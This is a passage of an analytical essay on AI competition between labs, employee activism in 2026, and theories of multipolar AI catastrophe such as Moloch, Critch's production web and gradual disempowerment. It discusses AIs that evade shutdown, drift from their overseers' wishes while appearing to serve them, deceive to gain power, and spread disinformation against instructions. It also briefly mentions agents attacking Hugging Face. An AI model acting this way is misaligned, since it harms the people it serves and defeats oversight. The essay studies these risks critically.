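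Amodei's best example is about hiring. When a candidate accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he's right, a handful of sought-after researchers can influence several companies by explaining why they took a job.

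The argument supplies the link Singer asked for between one company and the system, but it works only if Anthropic is replaceable as a developer and not as an example to other labs. Other labs would have to have built equally capable models at about the same time, so that Anthropic's add little danger, and none could have set the same example, so that its safety practices do a lot of good. Amodei admits that these two conditions can conflict, writing that the approach works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

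Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without the company, and that its example cuts this by a quarter, to 15 percent. If its competition also speeds everyone up enough to raise that risk by a fifth, to 18 percent, the company has still helped. If the extra speed raises it by half, to 22.5 percent, the world would have been safer without the company, even though it was the most careful lab. Nobody knows the real figures, and Amodei doesn't provide them when he says that Anthropic's record validates the strategy.

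The public record is mixed on whether one company can influence the others. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 tying its precautions to how dangerous its models became. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. They seem to have followed Anthropic's example, but the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

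Anthropic has said that it held back an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint can't have delayed the race by more than a few months. This suggests that Anthropic was replaceable then, but it doesn't show that the company is replaceable now that it builds some of the most capable models in the world. Labs copy each other's advances in capability too, as DeepSeek did when it followed OpenAI into reasoning models.

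Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, thought the company had talked itself into racing. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that its staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". But every lab can believe this at once, though at most one can be the most careful. If they all act on the belief, they all race, and each justifies racing by its distrust of the others.

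Amodei can reply that he doesn't recommend racing. He writes that the Race to the Top doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. But he also says in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying at the frontier. A company slightly behind might keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less, so an advocate of leading has to show that the extra influence is worth the extra speed.

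### The July letter

On July 28, 2026, days after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control it. It acknowledged that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

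A copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324 (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and DeepMind, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 percent of each company's employees. Senior people were much more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Those who signed included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

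Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the rival labs the same day, calling their discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist and chief executive were therefore publicly on different sides, which is a problem for treating a company as a single actor.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes a response from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." This is a reasonable reply to Amodei, who runs a company, although he could answer that stopping alone would achieve little. It makes much less sense for the other signatories, most of whom could stop only their own work. Sinofsky uses "they" for both the people who set a lab's pace and the people who work there.

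Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too mild. He objected that it called for stronger oversight without explaining how oversight would help once AI could improve itself. Thezvi would also have gone further but defended the cautious wording because it let people sign without agreeing about how large the danger was or when to act. The wording probably attracted more signatories, but it also left the companies free to endorse the letter without changing their behavior.

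### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on September 8 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI and for at most a few months at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. He also said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

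His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC11's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and attracted far less attention, a difference Paddo attributes to the people who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

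If paddo is right, asking how much difference Coxon made by himself is a mistake. Anthropic could probably replace him as a researcher, and without the replies, his posts might have been forgotten as quickly as earlier ones. But Hubinger and Marks were replying to his resignation, so their public statements also depended on it. People took Hubinger's words seriously partly because he still worked at Anthropic, which complicates the choice between leaving and staying.

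Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon didn't say what people were supposed to do. Coxon did suggest that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. But a ban would be up to governments, so his posts gave little guidance to a reader who wasn't a legislator, or to a colleague deciding whether to resign.

### Did employees change company policy?

By November, unease had spread well beyond the people willing to post about it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several researchers feared executives would choose profits over safety.

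The companies did become more cautious over the same months, but the order of events doesn't show that employees were the reason.

| What employees did | What the company did | Evidence about the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published the July letter | OpenAI halted some training | Altman blamed the Hugging Face attack |
| Coxon resigned on September 8 | Amodei called for pacing on September 12 | Amodei gave other reasons, but said he mostly agreed with Coxon |
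| Staff told Axios of their fears, published November 24 | Amodei revealed a training delay on November 30 | Anthropic had already mentioned such delays to Axios |

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) says that the labs paused training partly in response to employees' concerns, but gives no source for this. The dates make it doubtful for OpenAI's first halt, because Altman had already said on a podcast that OpenAI had partly stopped by the time thezvi wrote about the letter, the day after it appeared. The letter could still have influenced the longer halts in August and September. But on August 28, a month after endorsing the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

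Amodei published his September essay only four days after Coxon resigned, and the two reasons he gave for slowing down dated from the summer. Paddo thinks the essay's launch was coordinated with other chief executives, in which case Amodei was probably preparing it before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected when he published it or how strongly he worded it, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did.

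The training delay is the easiest case to judge. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it six days after Axios published the employees' fears. But an Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills, for the Axios article, about delays to a recent model's training to allow for more security. If this was the same delay, the Axios article can't have caused it. Employees might have asked for it privately, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

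The July letter has the best-documented effects, though they are changes in what people said. Anthropic and OpenAI issued statements supporting it, and Amodei's essay took up its title and linked to its website. Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, endorsed it a week later in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. The letter is also hard to describe as pressure from employees on their bosses, because several of the bosses signed it.

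Employees can change a company's policy when enough of them threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him lost their seats. Investors were also pressing for his return, but the employees had made a specific demand and a credible threat, because OpenAI had no one ready to replace 700 people. The signatories of the July letter made no such threat. Many of the OpenAI employees also owned shares that might have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed, whereas employees who want a lab to slow down may have to act against their financial interests.

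Even when employees change what their company does, another company may take its place. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. The program continued, and the data company Palantir reportedly took over Google's part.

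## Can a catastrophe happen that no one chose?

Project Maven continued without Google because another company was willing to do the work. Several writers on AI think a catastrophe could happen in a similar way. In their scenarios, humanity loses control of its future even though nobody wants a disaster and most people make choices that are sensible for them.

These arguments begin with choices by people and companies and end with a result for everyone, so each needs a mechanism to connect the two. Readers may also conclude too hastily that the outcome will be good if every AI does what its user wants, or that nobody could have acted otherwise if competition drives the outcome.

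### Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander asked why bad arrangements persist when everybody suffers from them: "if everyone hates the current system, who perpetuates it?" He took his answer, Moloch, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which the ancient god of that name destroys people's minds. Alexander personified the system to show how unlike a person it is, since nobody is in charge of it.

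His essay is about multipolar traps, competitions where anyone can get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. Once everyone has sacrificed it, nobody is ahead and they are all worse off. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen examples in the essay.

In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but every farm that releases its waste costs each farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers use filters, they earn $700 each. A farmer who disconnects his filter then earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Disconnecting gains a farmer $299 however many others have already done it, and if all thousand do it, they earn nothing. The mechanism is each farmer's incentive to disconnect: he saves the whole cost of the filter and bears only a thousandth of the damage his waste causes.

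Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* sorts the examples into prisoner's dilemmas, such as overfishing, and races to the bottom, such as populations that grow until they run short of food. The difference matters for AI because whoever holds out in a race to the bottom may disappear, leaving only the competitors who gave in. In a prisoner's dilemma, a farmer who keeps his filter is poorer than his neighbors but still in business.

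A $300 fine for running without a filter would save the lake. Alexander was worried about competition where nobody has the power to fine the competitors. He considered whether an authoritarian government could suppress it, but expected that a society that restrained itself would lose to foreign societies that didn't. He put his hope in a "Gardener", a superintelligence that would protect human values.

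### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) applied this kind of thinking to AI in more detail. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still ends up at the restaurant.

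His main example of a dangerous process is the "production web", which he tells in several versions. The first goes like this:

1. Competing companies build software that advises managers. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind, so the rest feel pressure to automate too.
3. The most automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing start trading mainly with each other. Within a few years they replace nearly all their workers, who get generous retirement packages.
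4. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. People receive plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm.
5. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary, to shut down.
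6. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Everyone dies in both of these versions too. Competitive pressure to produce drives all three versions, and Critch compares it to a control loop, like a thermostat that corrects any departure from its setting. Any company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't.

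Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that the explanation is about roles, such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market, more than about what a particular company does. This is close to Waltz's system image, and Critch is similarly modest about it. He thinks the combined behavior of many companies and AIs can also explain the catastrophe, and that the two explanations are compatible, as chemistry and biology are. They suggest different remedies. One is to give each AI strong preferences against harming people, and the other is to reduce the competitive pressure.

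The control loop may be weaker than the story requires. A reviewer who greatly admired the post still objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may refuse to deal with a business they distrust.

### Do the AIs have to fail the people they serve?

In the discussion under the post, Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, asked why any of these companies would want production for its own sake. He argued that an AI that runs a company and is aligned with its shareholders should want to benefit them, which includes making sure they can eat and breathe. Such an AI could automate everything, trade as fast and earn as much as its competitors, then spend the money as the shareholders wished. If food or oxygen ran short, it should work as hard to secure them as other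 AIs work to build factories. Christiano concluded that the AIs in the story were failing the people they served, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes that all the boards would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly, Critch suggests, because of antitrust law.

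Christiano didn't accept that this chief executive was aligned. He wrote that an AI keeping its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they really want is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

They were partly arguing about what it means to serve a user. An AI that obeys the order to go faster and stop asking questions follows the board's instructions but damages the board's interests. If serving a user means following instructions, every AI in the story could serve its user and the result could still be a catastrophe. If it means protecting the user's interests, these AIs don't serve their users. The story as Critch wrote it also has a more straightforward failure, because the AIs' real objectives came from training and nobody fully understands them.

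They also disagreed about how much wealth people would lose relative to others by keeping human values. Christiano estimated that if one person reinvested 95 percent of their income and spent the rest on living well, while everyone else reinvested 99 percent, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.) On either figure, the share of wealth held by someone who spends a little on human welfare shrinks very slowly.

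Critch imagined two rival cultures, one of which contains a small group that cares only about efficiency. The group's companies grow a little faster, so it gains influence, and the rival culture copies its methods to keep up. No single step is alarming enough for leaders to intervene. Christiano asked why this group would grow faster than people who cared about human welfare and still reinvested their money. Critch suggested that production-minded companies in both cultures would cooperate well with each other. Christiano pointed out that an American company that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose out to one that didn't. Critch's account doesn't explain why companies that compete for profit would cooperate so much better on production than on survival.

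Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that governments would fail to intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about 40 percent of the world's output and have an even larger share of the AI industry. They also regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. Their AI advisers, if honest, would tell leaders that they were about to die. Critch was less confident that rival powers would hold back. He put the chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10 percent or more.

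Critch eventually agreed with a reader that the production web story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it implausible. So the story shows how competition could lead companies to accept AIs that are less loyal than they would like. It doesn't show that perfectly loyal AIs would kill everyone.

### Natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM deterrence plan, gave a more general reason to expect the wrong AIs to win in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection works on any population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how widely they spread, even if they have no genes. AIs fit this description because developers build many different ones, copy the features of the successful ones, and abandon the rest.

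Hendrycks expects companies and armed forces to do much of the selecting and, under competitive pressure, to favor AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He calls such AIs selfish, meaning only that they spread their own traits at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. People cooperate with relatives and with anyone who can return a favor, but he doubts that either kind of cooperation would protect humans from AIs, because AIs would have more in common with each other than with us, and we might have little to offer them.

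A small advantage can compound into a large change that no one chose. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 percent of AI agents act without checking with people, and that in every round of purchases businesses make 10 percent more copies of each unchecked agent than of each cautious one. The ratio of unchecked to cautious agents then grows by a tenth each round. After 50 rounds, 54 percent of agents are unchecked, and after 100 rounds, 99 percent are. Each buyer only wanted slightly faster software. But if insurers charged enough for unchecked agents to cancel the 10 percent advantage, the proportions would stop changing.

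The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks applied the wrong kind of evolution to AI. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), they compare the development of AI to domestication, in which people do the selecting and can look ahead. Dog breeders, for example, can choose the gentler puppies. Even in a ruthless market, customers may prefer docile, obedient AIs. Boudry and Friederich agree, however, that AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

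But customers can select for honesty only if they can recognize it. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects Alexander's essay with an experiment by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models in 2025 to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. On social media, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement came with 189 percent more disinformation, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment can't show how real customers would react. It supports the first step of Hendrycks's argument, that competition leads to deception, but isn't evidence about whether such AIs would go on to displace humanity. The models also didn't follow their instructions, which is the kind of failure Christiano had in mind.

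### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that happens because society stops depending on people. This catastrophe doesn't require AIs to deceive anyone or seek power.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people can vote, boycott and strike, but also because these systems need people to keep them running. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People can buy coffee because many others earn a living by growing, shipping and serving it, and they can pay for it because their own work is useful to somebody.

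Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines might be less responsive still. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. Harmful ideologies have needed living people to spread them, which has limited how destructive they could be, but AIs could keep spreading an ideology that was fatal to humans.

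Even a healthy government might not correct a failing economy. It could tax AI profits and support people who had lost their jobs, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence both laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the extreme outcome, they can't get land, energy or food because AIs have outbid them.

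*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. It maps a path from capable AI to widespread use, then mass unemployment, and finally people who can't afford to live. It suggests that much of the risk management would have to come late in this process, for example by meeting people's basic needs.

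### Who would still be in charge?

The last step in that path assumes that people without wages have no income. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) points out that some people would still own shares, land and other capital. Aligned AIs could invest their money for them, and governments could tax whatever the AIs earned. He thinks the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding nearly all the power.

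Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose control. There would be only dozens of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could warn them about what was coming. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as a future in which researchers solve alignment but all humans are still disempowered. He also expects people to have time to respond, because disempowerment would be gradual.

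Kulveit replied in a comment on Davidson's post that AIs would serve institutions, and that the people at the top of an institution often serve it more than they control it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say over it. Another reader thought this was a poor example of gradual change. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution. Later kings gave up power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused.

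The reader is right about the kings, but Kulveit's point about institutions doesn't depend on them. Allison made a similar point about the navy in the Cuban missile crisis. Kulveit still needs to explain why leaders who could see they were losing power wouldn't change what the AIs were for. One of his co-authors suggested that leaders might accept a deal in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AIs took over afterwards.

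Davidson offered another explanation while trying to make the best case for the view he was criticizing. Customers might prefer AIs that flatter them, companies might stop offering truthful ones, and governments might want AIs that justified whatever they were doing to compete. Leaders would then get no warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that market pressure would work so strongly against truthful AIs. Companies could, for example, use truthful models internally even if they didn't sell them.

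He also complained that the paper was too abstract, as did a commenter on its LessWrong page, who asked for concrete scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and of a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. It is reasonable to question this assumption, because mass unemployment might bring down governments or lead voters to ban the machines that took their jobs, and AI progress might then stop long before people became powerless.

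Zvi is more sympathetic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he welcomes the paper as the first good account of a problem he had been trying to explain for some time, and says he knows of no good solution. But if Davidson is right, much of the problem is about who owns and controls AI, which people have long experience of fighting over.

### If every AI is loyal, will the outcome be good?

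Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI followed its instructions. They are right that loyal AIs wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. Suppose each fish farmer on a lake has a perfectly loyal AI adviser and asks it how to earn more this month. It will correctly tell him to disconnect his pollution filter. If all the farmers take this advice, they ruin the lake. It would be a fallacy of composition to infer that the lake was safe because every farmer had a good adviser.

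The opposite inference is also a mistake, a fallacy of division. One commenter under Critch's post reasoned that if the outcome was catastrophic, at least some of the individual AIs must have been misaligned, but the lake can be ruined even if every adviser is loyal.

Loyal advisers could still help a great deal. They would tell the farmers what was about to happen to the lake, and could draft a contract that fined anyone who disconnected. The optimist's inference therefore works if the users can reach and enforce an agreement. Davidson and Shulman expect they could, but Critch doubts it. Both sides gained some evidence in September 2026, when the heads of the leading labs endorsed pacing within hours of each other and consumers sued them for doing so within a week.

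The inference also holds only if everyone affected has an AI working for them. A company's AI could serve its shareholders perfectly and leave everybody else destitute. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but the shareholders might not, and some of them might have chosen it.

Extinction is different because it would also kill the users. If a farmer's adviser told him that disconnecting the filters would kill everyone on the lake, including him, he would have a much stronger reason to agree to a contract than if he expected to lose $700 a month. So if AI is loyal, extinction is considerably less likely than poverty or dictatorship.

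### If competition drives the outcome, could anyone have acted otherwise?

Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers everywhere to face pressure to replace people with AI. They write, "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." A defender of their argument illustrated it online with two competing teams of people and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The defender expects that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be the first team, and its humans will no longer be in control.

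A critic replied that the second team's AI could seek power in the same way as the first team's and let the humans decide later how to use that power. Keeping the humans alive in the meantime would be cheap, since feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1 percent of the world's output. The first team wins easily only if human control is a large disadvantage, or if even a tiny disadvantage is fatal.

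Even if the pressure really is overwhelming, it doesn't follow that each person had no choice. The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained why in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is roughly the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Many historians reject it because, when they look closely at how people developed a particular machine, they find that those people could have made different choices. Dafoe argued that both views can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis. Someone studying a continent over several centuries sees a trend rather than the individual choices they would see by studying one workshop for a year.

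He attributes the trend to economic and military competition. Societies try many ways of using technology. Those that find more productive or more powerful ways grow, and their rivals copy them, fall behind or lose wars. Given enough time, most of the surviving societies use technology in similar ways. Competition affects which choices last without forcing any particular society to make a particular choice.

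Free choices can lead to a nearly certain result. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to let AI run its own research, that each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing, and that one acceptance is enough to start a dangerous race. The chance that all ten refuse is less than 3 percent, so a race is almost certain, even though every company could refuse and most of them probably would.

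With only three companies, the chance that all refuse rises to 34 percent. If a law made each of the ten companies 99 percent likely to refuse, the chance that all refuse would be 90 percent. So the outcome is hard to avoid only while many companies decide separately. Critch similarly argues that it may be easier to persuade his whole group of walkers to skip the restaurant than to persuade one of them. He also considers the dangers in his stories tractable.

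Japan's history shows how much depends on the strength of the competition. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who came to power in 1603, the government restricted guns and foreign trade, and for more than two centuries it didn't keep up with Western weapons. It could do this safely because no foreign power seriously threatened it. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders disagreed bitterly about how to respond, but within a few decades the country had a modern army and navy. Competition made some kind of military modernization very likely, but it didn't determine who would lead the modernization or what kind of government Japan would have afterwards.

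People's motives matter as well. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is so pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100 percent selfish. It claims that the outcome would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. In the fish farm example, that isn't enough. A farmer's filter costs him $300, saves him $1 and saves the other farmers $999 in total. If he is 95 percent selfish, and so values a dollar for someone else at five cents, the filter is worth only about $51 to him and he will still disconnect it. He would have to value that dollar at about 30 cents to keep the filter running. But if the filter cost $50, a farmer who was 95 percent selfish would run it, while a completely selfish one would not. So cheaper safety measures and slightly better motives can together end a trap even when neither change is enough by itself.

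In AI, a few companies can still decide to hold back, as OpenAI did when it halted some of its training in 2026. The selection Dafoe describes also takes time, because less competitive groups have to fail or copy their rivals. A handful of companies and two governments are making the most important decisions about frontier AI over a few years, so selection has little time to work. It would work much faster if AIs ran thousands of companies and could copy a successful competitor in an afternoon.

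## When may a company, a state or a whole system be treated as one actor?

If competition eliminates groups that fall behind, an analyst may have little reason to look inside the ones that remain. A writer could say "OpenAI wants" or "China fears" and ignore the board meetings, ministries and petitions, because whoever won the internal arguments would soon have to do what every other competitor does. Scholars of international relations, most famously Waltz, have defended this shortcut for decades.

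### Why unlike states act alike

Twenty years after describing the three images, Waltz assumed in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states are unitary actors whose basic aim is to survive. He knew that real governments are less unified than this, but he thought two processes push states towards similar behavior, however they are organized internally.

One process that makes states behave alike is competition. After Prussia quickly defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major powers on the continent copied its military staff system. Britain and the United States didn't, and Waltz attributed this to their distance from the immediate contest. The other process is socialization, in which states that deal with each other pick up the same habits. Leon Trotsky, who ran Soviet foreign policy after the revolution of 1917, expected to issue a few proclamations and then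 close his department. Within five years, Soviet diplomats were bargaining with capitalist governments at a conference in Genoa, and Lenin was telling them to avoid big words.

Waltz took much of this from economics, treating states like firms and the international system like a market. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, calls the analogy an often overlooked part of the book. Waltz used it to answer people who, like Allison, wanted to study bureaucracies instead. According to Ray, he compared their approach to replacing a theory of the market with a theory of the firm, a mistake he thought no competent economist would make.

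The same distinction limits how far Waltz's theory can support an argument about an AI race. When the political scientist Colin Elman asked whether theories like this could explain foreign policy, Waltz replied in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) that his could not. It explains why states in similar positions behave similarly, while a theory of foreign policy has to explain why they behave differently. He wrote that outside pressures explain what a state does only when they dominate its internal disposition, "which seldom happens". "The United States must race because China is racing" is a claim about US foreign policy, so by Waltz's standard it needs evidence from inside the United States.

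Economics also gives little support to the claim that competition leaves a frontier lab no choice. In a perfectly competitive market, such as one with a hundred thousand wheat farmers, each firm has to do what its situation requires or go under, and Waltz agreed that nobody then needs a theory of the firm. When there are only a few sellers, the market limits what they can do but leaves them some choice, and economists can't predict their behavior with any certainty. Waltz said he had modeled international politics mainly on markets with few sellers. The handful of frontier companies that Amodei counted make up a market of this kind.

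### The "as if" defense

The economist Milton Friedman gave a more general defense of unrealistic assumptions, arguing that they should be judged by how well they predict. An expert billiard player doesn't solve equations before each shot, but you can predict his shots very well by supposing that he does, because he wouldn't be an expert if he didn't usually get the same result. Friedman thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they calculated how to earn the most. He expected firms that happened to do the most profitable thing, even out of habit or luck, to prosper and grow, while the others lost money.

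Treating a group as one actor might work for one question and not for another. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, makes a similar point about treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors selling an identical product. He would do this to predict how a new tax would affect cigarette prices. But it would have been a bad guide to how the companies would respond to price controls in the Second World War. Their costs rose, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes at the legal price. The companies made substantially more, apparently because each wanted to protect its brand and market share.

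An analyst could treat frontier labs as identical to estimate how they would respond to higher electricity prices. The same assumption would work poorly for predicting which labs would accept a pause, because that depends mostly on how they differ.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, review several decades of work on Friedman's selection argument and conclude that it holds in some economies and fails in others. One difficulty, which the economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950, is that a market can select only from behavior that already exists. A firm survives by doing better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. So an AI lab can lead the others without doing close to the best it could.

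Another problem is that the most profitable strategy may not be the safest for the firm. A firm that maximizes the profits it expects to pay its owners will keep only limited reserves, and sooner or later a run of losses will bankrupt it. In Blume and Easley's account, investors with mistaken expectations may also put money into firms that don't maximize profits, and whether those firms survive then depends on whether their investors do. Frontier labs have relied heavily on outside money, so for now they depend on what investors believe about AI as well as on what customers will pay for.

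### A race that may be run once

Selection justifies ignoring what goes on inside a competitor only if mistakes do enough damage to remove or reform whoever makes them. The competition also has to run for many rounds, and the penalty has to arrive before the competitor benefits from the mistake. These conditions are implicit in the economists' arguments, but neither Friedman nor Blume and Easley presented them as a test or had AI in mind.

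Ordinary competition between labs meets the conditions fairly well. Labs release new models every few months, customers can switch, and a lab with a bad product finds out quickly. When OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, an analyst who knew nothing about DeepSeek's management could have predicted that other labs would build them.

Competition between states is a worse fit. Waltz himself noted in 1979 that few states die, while many firms do. His argument therefore had to rely on governments copying what worked for others, which they may do slowly or not at all.

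The argument from selection applies least well to a race to superintelligence if, as advocates of racing believe, the first to finish gains a decisive strategic advantage, because there would be no second round. Suppose 100 reckless labs each have a 5 percent chance of a ruinous accident with every generation of models. After 50 generations, about eight would be left, and an observer could reasonably conclude that surviving labs tend to be careful. After one generation, about 95 would be left. Winning a single race therefore wouldn't show whether the winner was wise, lucky or reckless.

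Selection can also favour a lab that makes a mistake. A lab that skips a month of testing gains customers straight away, while the harm may come years later and fall mostly on other people. This gives some support to the prediction that labs will cut corners, but none to the assumption that they will weigh the risk of catastrophe correctly.

Arguments for and against racing both depend on governments doing something they have had no practice at. Aschenbrenner's case for racing assumes that the United States would use its lead wisely, and the payoff tables in *The Manhattan Trap* assume that states calculate well enough to hold back.

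A defender of these models can rely on foresight instead of selection. No leader has fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons ready to destroy each other's cities, but Waltz expected leaders to avoid one because they could picture the result. This defense is reasonable, and it may be enough for AI if the danger becomes equally obvious. But it makes the argument depend on what a few people believe, so the analyst has to look inside the company or state.

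How much freedom those people have also matters. The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational choice theories work best when the environment severely limits what people can do. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, summarizes their examples. Peasants close to starvation avoid risks, whatever their personalities, because one bad harvest could kill them. Political parties are more predictable than voters because they have to compete for office. In such cases, you could replace every individual and still see much the same behavior.

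Frontier labs are far from running out of money. OpenAI halted its most advanced training in September 2026 while reportedly seeking billions from investors. A startup with two months of cash is much easier to treat as a simple profit-seeker than a company with that much freedom to choose.

### Wendt's objection

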